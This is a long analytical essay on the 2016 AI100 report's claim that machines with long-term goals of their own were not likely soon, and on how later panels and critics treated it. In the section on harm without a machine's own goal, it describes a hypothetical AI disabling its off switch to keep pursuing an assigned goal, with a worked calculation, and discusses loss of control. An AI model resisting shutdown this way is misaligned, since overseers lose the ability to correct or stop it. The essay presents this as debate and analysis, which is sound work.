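# The 2016 AI100 report's claim that machines with long-term goals of their own were not likely soon

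## What the 2016 report said, and on what basis

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that convenes a new panel of experts about every five years to assess artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel, which had 17 members and released its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, on 1 September 2016. The panel wrote in the executive summary (p. 4), "No machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed ..."

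In the sentence before the claim about long-term goals, the panel disagreed with "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press" and saw "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The sentence after the claim begins with "Instead" and forecasts increasingly useful applications by 2030, with possibly profound benefits for society and the economy. This order makes the claim look like the reason for the reassurance, although the panel never explicitly said it was. A few lines later, the panel warned that a society that met AI mainly with fear and suspicion would slow the technology or drive it underground, and so hold back work on making it safe.

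### The study and its panel

AI100 grew out of an earlier exercise. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of AI researchers to think about the long-term effects of their work. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the group, which met in February 2009 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. One subgroup considered popular fears of losing control of intelligent machines. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The subgroup wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes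 were unlikely.

The 2016 panel drew some of its members, as well as its format, from the 2009 Asilomar study. Five of its 17 members (Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Milind Tambe and Stone) are listed as participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. So are four of the seven members of AI100's Standing Committee, which recruits each panel and sets its task. The overlap may help explain why the 2016 wording is so close to the 2009 conclusion. But opinion in the wider field had shifted in between. Looking back about five years after Asilomar, Selman described in *Intelligence Explosion* a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

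When Horvitz took the idea of a permanent study to Stanford, his *Reflections and Framing* (2014) listed loss of control among 18 topics for future panels. He asked whether it was possible, how it might happen, and what research would make it less likely. He thought that even unwarranted anxieties deserved study.

The Standing Committee asked the first panel to consider how AI might change daily life in a typical North American city by 2030. The panel chose eight areas, including transport, healthcare, education and employment. It did not discuss Horvitz's questions about loss of control at length. Because the study focused on city life, it left out military uses altogether, though the committee added that it did not mean to play down their importance. The panel therefore found no imminent threat to humankind without studying military uses, the field in which people most deliberately build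 machines to do harm.

AI was entering daily life sooner than the organisers had expected, and the panel worked fast. Barbara Grosz, the Harvard computer scientist who chaired the Standing Committee, and Stone describe the schedule in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018): online brainstorming, one full day of drafting in February 2016, rounds of revision, and a last meeting in July to settle the main messages. They concede that the haste left the panel less varied in geography and discipline than they would have liked. The members deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because they wanted a sober assessment by people at the centre of the field. The panel had thus largely set aside the views of those who feared uncontrollable machines, so the sentence on page 4 should not be read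 as the outcome of a long argument with them.

### Related statements in the report

The members returned to this theme several times, in stronger and weaker terms. On page 6 they wrote that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". This goes well beyond the claim that machines with long-term goals of their own were not likely soon, since it concerns what anyone could ever build. Stone (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the sentence and stood by it, but left out the words "or probably even possible".

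The panel said on page 7 that none of the approaches it had considered amounted to a "general purpose" AI. On page 10 it judged that near-term systems were unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", but that people would be able to use AI for harmful purposes.

The passage most relevant to the forecasting part of the claim is on page 42, where the panel expected advances to come gradually, without "sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", giving society time to adapt. But the panel added that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data "can occasionally lead to novel, game-changing applications". The sentence on page 4 does not include this qualification.

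### AI as the panel found it in 2016

The AI that the panel surveyed was a collection of separate applications, each of which, the panel wrote, "typically requires years of specialized research and careful, unique construction". Stone made the same point in The Daily Texan's *UT professor leads first panel for 100 year artificial intelligence study* (2016). He said that engineers had no single artificial intelligence they could "sprinkle" over any product to make it smarter. Work on self-driving cars, he said, brings laundry-folding robots no closer, though people assume that if a car can drive itself, a robot should be able to fold the laundry.

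Most of the recent progress had come from deep learning, a method that trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Deep learning had made speech recognition practical on phones and had let computers beat people for the first time at some narrowly defined image-classification tasks. But the AI100 report described researchers as only now shifting from systems that reacted to set requests to systems that could hold a dialogue. Google's self-driving cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles, but home robots were mostly vacuum cleaners.

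For a claim about goals, the most relevant technique of the time was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Then the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that links each state to an action, and training changes the policy so that actions which lead to more reward become more likely. The usual target is the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

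G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later is worth about a third as much as the same reward now; at γ = 0.99, it is worth about nine-tenths as much. In the standard set-up, the designer picks γ and so sets how far into the future rewards still affect what the agent does. The designer also decides what earns a reward, so the goal is an assigned goal, meaning one that a person gives to the system through a reward, a program or an instruction.

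The leading example in 2016 was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had just beaten a human champion at the board game Go. Its makers first trained it on a database of expert human games, then had it play many games against itself and improve through reinforcement learning. During a game, it searched through possible continuations and planned many moves ahead towards a win, but people had chosen that aim, and AlphaGo stopped pursuing it when the game ended. The panel noted that problems of representation and scale had kept reinforcement learning largely inside universities for decades, and that it was only beginning to have practical successes. The panel expected it to move AI from recognising patterns towards taking actions in the real world.

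The word "agent" has a wide sense and a narrow one. In remarks for the World Economic Forum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the thermostat as an example of the wide sense, because it perceives the temperature, acts by switching the heater on or off, and has an objective. Agents in this sense were everywhere in 2016. In the narrower sense now common, an AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and reacting to the results. Many such agents are built around a large language model, a network trained on huge quantities of text to predict and produce more of it. Stone described these "agentic" systems in 2025 as language models that call on external tools or interact with one another, and the 2016 panel had no such systems to examine.

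### What the claim rests on

The sentence making this claim appears once, in the executive summary, and the panel gave no separate argument for it there or in the chapters that follow. The members did not define "self-sustaining" or "intent", attach a probability to "likely", or put a date on the "near future". They also left the claim out of the main messages they printed in the margins.

The report's other uses of "goal" and "intent" do little to clarify the claim. In a historical appendix, the panel described the chess program Deep Blue as searching for moves that lead to a win and called the win a "goal", so it cannot have meant that machines had no goals at all. The panel mentioned intent in a passage on criminal law, which requires an "intending mind", but left the courts to decide whom to hold accountable when software does something that would be a crime if a person did it. On page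 12, it placed thermostats, Go programs and animal brains on a single spectrum of intelligence, along which autonomy varies by degree. This makes it harder to say at what point a machine would start to have long-term goals of its own, and the panel did not try to identify that point.

Any support has to come from the rest of the report, and it is stronger for the observation that no such machines existed in 2016 than for the forecast that none were likely soon. A panel with members from Microsoft Research, several leading universities and X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, was well placed to make the observation. The forecast seems to depend on two expectations, that AI would stay specialised and that it would advance in small steps. If those two expectations failed, the forecast would lose most of its support. Grosz and Stone were still calling a general-purpose AI "science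 fiction" in 2018. Relatedly, the panel expected some older approaches to AI to return as practitioners came to see the "inevitable limitations" of relying on end-to-end deep learning, in which a network learns a whole task directly from data.

### First reception

The claim got a good deal of attention for a sentence with so little support. Horvitz gave it half a slide in a December 2016 presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016). He put it directly below the finding of no imminent threat, under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'". The slide omitted the forecast of useful applications that comes next in the report, so the two sentences together read as an answer to fears of a machine takeover.

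Reporters read them in much the same way. ScienceAlert quoted the claim in full, said it meant that AI could not yet plot world domination, and concluded, "So we're safe for now, then." GeekWire told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least the next 15 years. That was the period covered by the study as a whole, and the panel had not given a date for this claim. In Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us*, Bruce Brown added that robots concerned with "their own longevity" were far beyond current interest or capabilities. Concern for one's own longevity is one possible reading of "self-sustaining", but it is a demanding one that the panel had not spelled out.

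AI100's own publicity emphasized other topics. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* focused on jobs, fairness and the eight areas of city life, and did not mention the claim. Grosz and Stone also omitted it two years later when they listed a sample of the report's most important messages.

The Standing Committee expected people to check the forecasts. It wrote in the preface that future panels, researchers and members of the public would look back on the assessment as they made new ones, and it hoped the first report would be useful for "both its failures and successes" in predicting the course of AI.

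## What the claim means and whether it supports the reassurance

For the claim to be false, a machine would need both intent and a goal that is long-term and self-sustaining. Whether any machine qualifies depends on how strictly one reads each of these terms, and the AI100 panel defined none of them. The weak and strong readings that follow are an interpretation of the sentence, not distinctions the panel drew.

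### Four conditions and three machines

A goal in the weak sense is any target a machine acts to reach, such as a room temperature of 20 degrees. In the strong sense, it is an outcome in the wider world that the machine can reach in many ways, and it tries another if the first fails.

"Long-term" could refer to how long a machine keeps working at something or to how far ahead it plans. Either is enough for the weak reading, but the strong reading requires the machine to plan over months or years.

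A goal is self-sustaining in the weak sense if the machine keeps pursuing it without people renewing it. In the strong sense, the machine also secures what it needs to keep going, such as electricity, computing power and protection against shutdown. The panel used "self-sustaining" to describe goals rather than machines, which slightly favours the weak sense. Digital Trends interpreted it in the strong sense, describing robots concerned for their own longevity.

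Intent is the hardest of the four. In the weak sense, a machine has intent if it represents an aim and plans towards it, and if knowing that aim is the best way to predict what the machine will do. In the strong sense, the aim must also be the machine's own. HuffPost's *Being Human in the Age of Intelligent Machines* read the claim more strongly still, reporting that the panel insisted that self-conscious machines that think and act for themselves would probably never exist. The claim does not mention consciousness and covers only the "near future".

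The table applies these readings to a thermostat, AlphaGo and an imaginary chess program. The imaginary program's only goal is to win as many games as possible, but it is far more capable than any real chess program and can act on the computers around it as well as on the board.

| Condition | Thermostat | AlphaGo | Imaginary chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Long-term | Weak (runs for years, plans nothing) | Weak (plans many moves ahead, for one game) | Strong |
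| Self-sustaining | Weak | Weak (within one game) | Strong |
| Intent | Neither | Weak | Weak |

If persistence within a single game counts, AlphaGo meets all four weak readings, so on those readings the claim was already false when it was published. The panel is very unlikely to have meant any of them, because it discussed AlphaGo in the same report.

The strong readings create the opposite problem, mostly because they involve intent. Without an agreed test for whether an aim is a machine's own, no observation would show that the claim had failed. A doubter can always trace the aim to a program, a reward, an instruction or the machine's training data, and say that it isn't really the machine's own. But human aims can also be traced to evolution and upbringing, and people still call them their own.

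The most useful reading is in between, taking "goal" and "long-term" in the strong sense and "intent" in the weak sense. It requires only that the machine keep going without people renewing the goal. No machine in 2016 came close to meeting this requirement, but evidence could show that a later machine did. The imaginary chess program would easily meet it, even though its aim came from people.

### "Nor are they likely" in the "near future"

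The panel used "near future" loosely. On page 20 it forecast that sensing algorithms would "in the near future" outperform people at the perception that driving requires. It thought automated perception was already close to human level on well-defined tasks, so there it presumably meant a few years. In the executive summary, however, the sentence after the claim begins with "Instead" and covers the years up to 2030, and the contrast works best if both sentences cover the same period. The forecast period ended by the early 2020s if the panel meant a few years, but lasts until 2030 if it meant the longer period.

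"Not likely" is a judgement of probability, so the arrival of such a machine would count against the panel without strictly proving it wrong. How heavily it would count depends on the probability, which the panel never gave. "Not likely" could fairly describe a 10% chance or a 40% chance. One common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0. If such a machine appeared, the 10% forecast would score 0.81 and the 40% forecast would score 0.36.

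### The argument behind the reassurance

The panel put the claim directly after its reassurance about an imminent threat, and Horvitz paired the two on his slide. If the claim is meant as a reason for the reassurance, a premise is missing. With that premise supplied, the argument would run as follows:

1. An imminent threat to humankind from AI would require a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent.
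2. No such machine exists.
3. No such machine is likely in the near future.

Therefore, there is no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind.

This is a reconstruction, since the panel wrote the second and third premises and the conclusion but not the first. Digital Trends quoted the panel's chair, Stone, as saying that some people fear robots will do unwanted things "spontaneously", which is some evidence that he had a similar argument in mind. Other sceptics have been more explicit. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* lists, among the ideas behind the worry, the idea that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals".

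The argument is valid only if "such a machine" means the same thing throughout. On the weak readings, the second premise is false, because AlphaGo existed. On the strongest readings, the second and third premises seem true, but the first becomes implausible, because it is hard to see why a machine would need an aim that was truly its own, let alone consciousness, to be dangerous. The argument is most likely to succeed on the intermediate reading.

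Even then, the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. If there were a one-in-ten chance of a machine that could threaten humankind, such a machine would be unlikely but still a cause for concern. To get from "not likely" to "no cause for concern", the panel would have needed to argue that the probability was much lower, or give some reason to think the danger manageable.

### Harm without a goal of the machine's own

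Most of the criticism applies to the unstated first premise. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell attributed the danger to what he called the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot state everything they care about, so a sufficiently capable machine may do great harm while pursuing exactly what they asked for. His present-day example was the social-media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by manipulating what users want.

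Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a review of *Human Compatible*, contests that example, citing studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers. Even if Russell is right about social media, the harm falls well short of a threat to humankind. A badly specified objective could threaten humankind only if a very capable system pursued it, and nobody had such a system in 2016. The machines of 2016 were therefore safe in this respect whether or not their goals were their own, so the objection undermines the reason for the reassurance more than the reassurance itself.

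A machine could also cause harm through instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach some other goal. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable planner has reason to seek both, whatever its designers asked for. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, using a chess-playing robot as an example, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012.

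A small calculation with the imaginary chess program shows how this works. Suppose it wins with probability p if it keeps running, and people switch it off before the end with probability d. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of winning is (1 − d)p. Suppose it can disable the switch, but the effort distracts it and lowers its chance of winning to q. A program that maximises its chance of winning will disable the switch whenever

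q > (1 − d)p.

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.72, so the program would disable the switch even if doing so cut its chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.75. Its objective does not include survival. Russell likewise argued that a machine would resist shutdown because it would otherwise fail at the task people gave it, not because it "wants to stay alive".

A machine with only an assigned goal could be "self-sustaining", even on the strong reading, if it could represent its own shutdown and had some way to prevent it. AlphaGo had neither ability, since its only possible actions were moves on a Go board.

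Several prominent researchers rejected this line of thought. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. The calculation above is a fairly direct answer to that. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and member of the 2016 panel, objected instead that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had set it would also have to understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell replied that the machine might understand perfectly well, but that nothing in its objective would make the trouble matter. His reply seems right for a machine with a fixed objective, but less clearly so for one trained to take account of people's wishes in general, where Brooks's point is stronger.

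Russell's own remedy relies on a machine of roughly that kind. As Slate Star Codex explains it, the machine treats a person's commands as evidence about what the person really wants, but remains uncertain about what that is. If the person rushes to switch it off, the machine takes this as evidence that carrying on would make things worse, and allows the shutdown. If the idea is sound, a machine could have long-term goals and still accept shutdown, so having such goals need not make it a threat. Russell conceded that nobody had a working example that could cope with the full complexity of human preferences.

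The simplest objection to the first premise is misuse. A person with harmful long-term goals can use a machine that has none, as the panel had granted. The objection fails if "AI is a threat" refers only to AI acting by itself, and Stone seems to have had that distinction in mind in 2025. He expected no appreciable danger to humanity's existence from AI "on its own", but was unsure whether defences would keep pace with people who used AI with evil intentions. Read this way, the reassurance is more defensible but covers less than most readers would have assumed.

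The people behind AI100 were aware of the problem of badly specified objectives. In his 2016 slides, Horvitz listed the study of "specification, robustness, control of behavior" among the needs that the 2009 Asilomar meeting had identified. The panel also included methods to assess and affect the safety of AI among the research it wanted funded (p. 44), but it did not connect any of this to the claim.

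### The replies of 2016

The first responses from outside the panel appeared with the report, in Will Knight's article for MIT Technology Review, also available as gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Knight quoted the claim and described the study as "something of a rebuttal" to alarmist pronouncements. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, welcomed it as a refreshing change.

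Russell told Knight that he agreed with the panel that there was no cause for concern about an imminent threat. But he rejected the idea "that there is no long-term risk", which he thought the panel had implied by dismissing people with long-term concerns. The panel never wrote that there was no long-term risk, but its remark that superhuman robots were probably not even possible gives Russell's inference some support.

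Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which studies technologies that might threaten humanity's existence, objected to that remark in particular. He called it controversial and said that some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic. According to Knight, Tegmark also suggested that the panel had too hastily dismissed the risks from unforeseen technological shifts. This second point is more relevant here because it bears on the forecast in the third premise.

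The panel's own evidence gives Tegmark some support. On the same page as the claim, it called the rate of progress in AI "patchy and unpredictable". On page 20 it noted that no team finished the 2004 desert race for self-driving cars run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, but that "speedy and surprising progress" followed over the next eight years. The panel might have taken this as a reason to allow more room for another surprise.

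Russell was harsher in *Human Compatible* (2019). He quoted the remark about superhuman robots and wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He complained that the panel had offered no arguments or evidence, and he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against perceived attacks. His complaint about missing arguments is fair, but he dropped the panel's "probably" when he restated its view, and he did not address the sentence about long-term goals in that passage.

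### What the experts thought

Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Knight that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". On 20 September 2016 he published some data of his own in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. That March, the AAAI had sent one anonymous question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. It asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined in his 2014 book of that name as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%:

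| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 74 of the 80 respondents chose either more than 25 years or "never". He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main complaint was that Etzioni had asked about dates and drawn a conclusion about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They added that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the 100 most-cited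 AI researchers about the consequences. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell make the stronger case, although Bostrom's figure is less dramatic than it may sound because it combines moderately bad outcomes with catastrophic ones. Very few of the fellows who replied to Etzioni expected superintelligence by 2041. That supports the panel's forecast only if a machine would have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, and Etzioni did not ask the fellows about machines with long-term goals.

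Dafoe and Russell also rejected the first premise of the reconstructed argument almost explicitly. They wrote that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". It comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. In a short, conciliatory response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not address the point that his question had left out danger.

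### Early work on a distant danger

In both articles, Russell argued that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. He and Dafoe made a similar comparison to climate change. The argument holds even if the panel was right that no threat was imminent. It matters because many readers took "not imminent" to mean that they could stop worrying.

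The two sides may have disagreed less in practice than their tone suggested. Russell ended his chapter on the debate by quoting a remark that sceptics and believers recommend much the same thing: a few bright people should start on the early parts of the problem, and nobody should panic or ban AI research.

Grosz and Stone answered questions about the report in 2018, and their position fits that description fairly well. They said the panel had concentrated on specialised technologies already entering daily life because generalised intelligence was much further off. They repeated Stone's warning against generalising from one machine skill to another. They also wanted broad deliberation to begin immediately, partly to make sure AI systems would be safe and trustworthy.

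Grosz and Stone's defence of the report's scope is reasonable, and it gives some support to the forecast, since a machine confined to one narrow task is unlikely to pursue long-term goals in the wider world. It gives less support to the unstated first premise, because they relied on AI staying specialised, and their defence would not cover a general system that people had given a badly chosen objective.

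## What the 2021 and 2026 panels said

AI100 has two ways of checking its earlier work. The main one is for each new panel to return to a list of 12 standing questions and, as AI100 puts it, "answer them anew in a changed world". The second panel also attached notes to passages of the 2016 report.

The standing questions are of limited help with the claim about long-term goals. The first panel organised its report around eight areas of city life, so the second panel had no earlier answers to compare with its own. Also, none of the questions is about whether machines have goals of their own. The closest are Question 5, on the prospects for more general AI, and Question 10, on the most pressing dangers.

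Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the second panel, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. Both panels had 17 members, but only the MIT roboticist Julie Shah served on both, so the other 16 members of the second panel had no earlier wording of their own to defend.

### The notes on the 2016 report

The 2021 panel added notes to the online version of the 2016 report, as pop-up text and links, where a comparison between the two reports was "illuminating" (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021, *Annotations on the 2016 Report*). In the executive summary, the panel commented on the lines about deep learning, self-driving cars, healthcare, deliveries and "potentially profound positive impacts". It did not annotate the claim about long-term goals or the finding that AI was no imminent threat to humankind.

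This was probably deliberate, because the phrase about profound positive impacts comes from the sentence right after the claim. The 2021 panel may have thought the claim was still true and needed no comment, or it may have had nothing in its own report to compare with it. Either way, it neither confirmed nor withdrew the claim.

The 2021 panel openly corrected its predecessor on other matters, most clearly on self-driving cars. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) had said that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace". The first panel expected cars to become better drivers than people, and city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work as a result. Progress was slower than it forecast.

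The panel that corrected the forecasts on cars would presumably also have corrected the claim about goals if it had thought the claim plainly wrong, so its silence is some evidence of agreement. The evidence is weak because the claim about goals is harder to check. Self-driving cars are visibly not yet commonplace, but the first panel gave no test for a self-sustaining goal and no date by which to apply one.

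Littman and colleagues focus on military uses and social harm when they summarise how the two reports differ. They note that the 2016 panel often balanced a possible harm against an abstract picture of a better future, to be reached "through careful deployment", and that by 2021 many of the harms were "no longer hypothetical". They do not apply this criticism to the passage about long-term goals, but it fits fairly well, since the first panel dismissed a fear there and went straight on to the benefits it expected by 2030.

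### Who set the goals in 2021

The state-of-the-art applications of 2021 were all still narrow AI, built to excel at specific tasks, according to AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* The panel used AlphaGo as its example, writing that the method for producing the Go player was general, "but the Go player was not". Later versions needed far less help from human games and could even learn without being given the rules, but what they learned was still useful only for the game they had learned to play.

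The panel's most relevant remarks on goals concern reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's only reward came from winning or losing. The panel thought that systems in the real world might need a richer set of rewards, but noted that a human programmer usually defines these rewards and fits them to one kind of task, so the goals were still assigned.

The main exception it discussed was intrinsic motivation, a general reward that is meant to be useful in any task. Usually it is a reward for novelty. The agent earns it by exploring unfamiliar parts of a problem, or by making a wrong prediction and so having something to learn. In a simple version, the designer adds a bonus to the ordinary reward:

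total reward = task reward + β/√N

N is the number of times the agent has been in its current situation, and β (beta) sets how much novelty counts. If β is 1, the bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent has a reason to move on.

An agent of this kind would keep exploring even if the task reward were always zero. It is the closest thing in the panel's answer to a machine that keeps acting without people renewing its goal. But it falls well short of what the 2016 panel seems to have had in mind. A person still chose the bonus, which draws the agent towards whatever it has seen least rather than towards a lasting outcome in the wider world. The bonus also shrinks as the surroundings become familiar.

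The panel described such methods as "only early steps" towards general AI. They were promising in restricted settings such as video games, but nobody had yet shown that they could handle the variety of real problems. The panel also said that AI systems remained "very far" from people in common sense, which it took to include knowing what causes what. It raised the possibility that they would never acquire common sense or general intelligence without a closer connection to the physical world.

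All this supports the observation that no machine with long-term goals of its own existed in 2021. A system with a poor grasp of cause and effect could hardly plan towards a distant outcome and find another route when the first one failed. The support for the forecast is weaker, because the panel did not estimate how quickly the gaps would close and described one technique that might help to close them. The transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, could learn from unlabelled text by predicting missing words. It also worked on images and protein structures, and the panel's illustrations included the grammar checker in Google Docs. The panel called it a promising tool for building more general systems.

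### Losing control without a machine that wants it

The second panel sounded less like the first when it discussed the dangers of AI. In AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?*, it wrote that "the implications of losing meaningful control" over AI systems become more concerning as the systems grow more capable and more integrated into society's infrastructure. It then mentioned research on making AI rely less on "explicit, and easily misspecified, objectives".

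In its footnotes, the panel cited Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) for the first sentence and a progress report from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research group that Russell founded, for the second. It also discussed Russell and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people really want, in one of its notes on the 2016 report. The panel therefore knew his argument about badly specified objectives.

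In both sentences, the concern grows with what the systems can do and how much people rely on them, whether or not the machines have goals of their own. Someone who accepts this would reject the unstated premise behind the 2016 reassurance, that the danger depends on machines having such goals.

One of the panel's medical examples shows how a badly chosen objective does harm on a small scale, although the panel presented it as a case of racial bias. A health-services algorithm from the company Optum helped decide which patients might benefit from extra care. Its designers left race out of the data and had it estimate each patient's future cost to the healthcare system as a measure of how ill the patient was. But at the same level of medical need, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 less per year, so the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed. The algorithm had no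 long-term goal or intent, and the harm arose because its designers had it estimate the wrong thing.

This falls far short of a threat to humankind, and the panel did not claim otherwise. It discussed control and objectives in only those two sentences of a long answer. It next mentioned machines that can "spy and even kill at scale", and then turned to "subtler dangers": excessive faith in technical solutions, biased policing and sentencing software, disinformation, and medical systems that fail outside the data they learned from. Nearly all of these problems come from people who build AI carelessly, trust it too much or use it to deceive others.

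### Agreement or a change of concern?

The 2021 report could be read as continued agreement with the claim. The panel found only narrow AI, described rewards that programmers usually set, and criticised the view of AI as a cure-all "when it is merely a tool". It also wrote in its conclusion that complete autonomy was not AI's eventual goal, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it concerns what the field is trying to build. The 2016 panel had predicted what machines would be like, and developers can build a very autonomous system without regarding complete autonomy as the purpose of AI.

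Alternatively, the panel's concern may have shifted away from whether machines have goals of their own. Its remarks on control and misspecified objectives suggest this, as does the long list of harms from systems with no such goals.

These readings are compatible, and each seems right about a different part of the report. The first panel would have had little reason to dispute what the second wrote about the state of the technology. But the second panel no longer took comfort from the absence of machines with their own goals. Its concern shifted mostly towards the harm that companies, governments and criminals do with AI, and only slightly towards the loss of control that worried Russell, so it would be a stretch to say that the 2021 panel had come to share his view.

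### The third report

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, chaired the third panel, which published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. The panel had 12 members, including Toby Walsh, who had also served on the 2021 panel.

The panel condensed its findings into 12 key takeaways, which *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists in full. None of them addresses the 2016 claim or contains the words "goal", "intent", "autonomy" or "control". The panel may have discussed the claim in its longer answers, so the takeaways do not show whether it endorsed or rejected the claim.

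The panel mainly used the 2021 report for comparison, not the 2016 one. Smith describes it as comparing developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. Wooldridge made the same comparison in a talk at Stanford on 18 November. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announced the talk, said it would end with the 2021 predictions and why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. Scaling means building AI with ever more data and computing power. The announcement also listed "agentic systems" among the advances to be covered, but did not address whether such systems have goals of their own.

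The tenth takeaway is the closest to the subject. In it, the panel wrote that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", whereas the 2016 panel had opened its overview by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels "fictional". The tenth takeaway does not retract the claim about goals, however, because the panel did not name the risks there. A machine that escapes human control would fit the description, but so would several other risks.

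In its takeaway on cybersecurity, the panel called the field a major area of risk for the abuse of AI, and also a possible area where powerful systems "might cause real-world harms". The panel seems to distinguish people misusing a system from a system doing damage in some other way. Here too, it is unclear whether the panel was thinking of accidents, badly chosen objectives or something closer to intent.

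The change since 2016 is much clearer for general AI. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes Wooldridge as saying that powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" since 2021. The first panel had found no "general purpose" AI. Wooldridge's statement does not contradict the claim about long-term goals, because a tool can be useful for almost anything without having a goal of its own. It does contradict one of the two expectations on which the forecast seems to rest, that AI would stay specialised.

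The other expectation, that AI would advance in small steps, has also held up poorly. In its last takeaway, the 2026 panel called the pace of the previous five years unprecedented and wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be. It expected just as many surprises in the next five years if that pace continued. But it thought scaling was running into shortages of data and computing power, and that progress would depend more on giving systems time to reason. Constantin quotes the panel's warning that the report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

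The table compares the positions of the three panels. The column for 2026 covers only the 12 takeaways and Wooldridge's statement.

| Subject | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | None exists | Early steps only | General-purpose tools in everyday use |
| Machines' own long-term goals | None, and not likely soon | No direct statement; programmers usually set rewards | No statement |
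| Loss of control | No imminent threat from AI | More concerning as capability grows | No direct statement; "science fiction" risks emerging |
| Military uses | Outside the study | A matter of national security | A "transformative force in active conflicts" |
| Pace of progress | Mostly gradual | Important progress, but far from general AI | Unprecedented, and few predicted it |

The row on military uses matters more for the 2016 report's reassurance than for its claim about machines with long-term goals. The 2016 panel left out military uses, but the later panels covered them, and by 2026 the panel could describe military AI as already used in wars.

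## How AI agents built since 2016 compare with the claim

Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2016 claim against the AI agents that companies now build from language models. The comparison below is therefore an interpretation, based on studies that researchers did for other purposes, mostly to find out how capable or safe the agents are.

### From language model to agent

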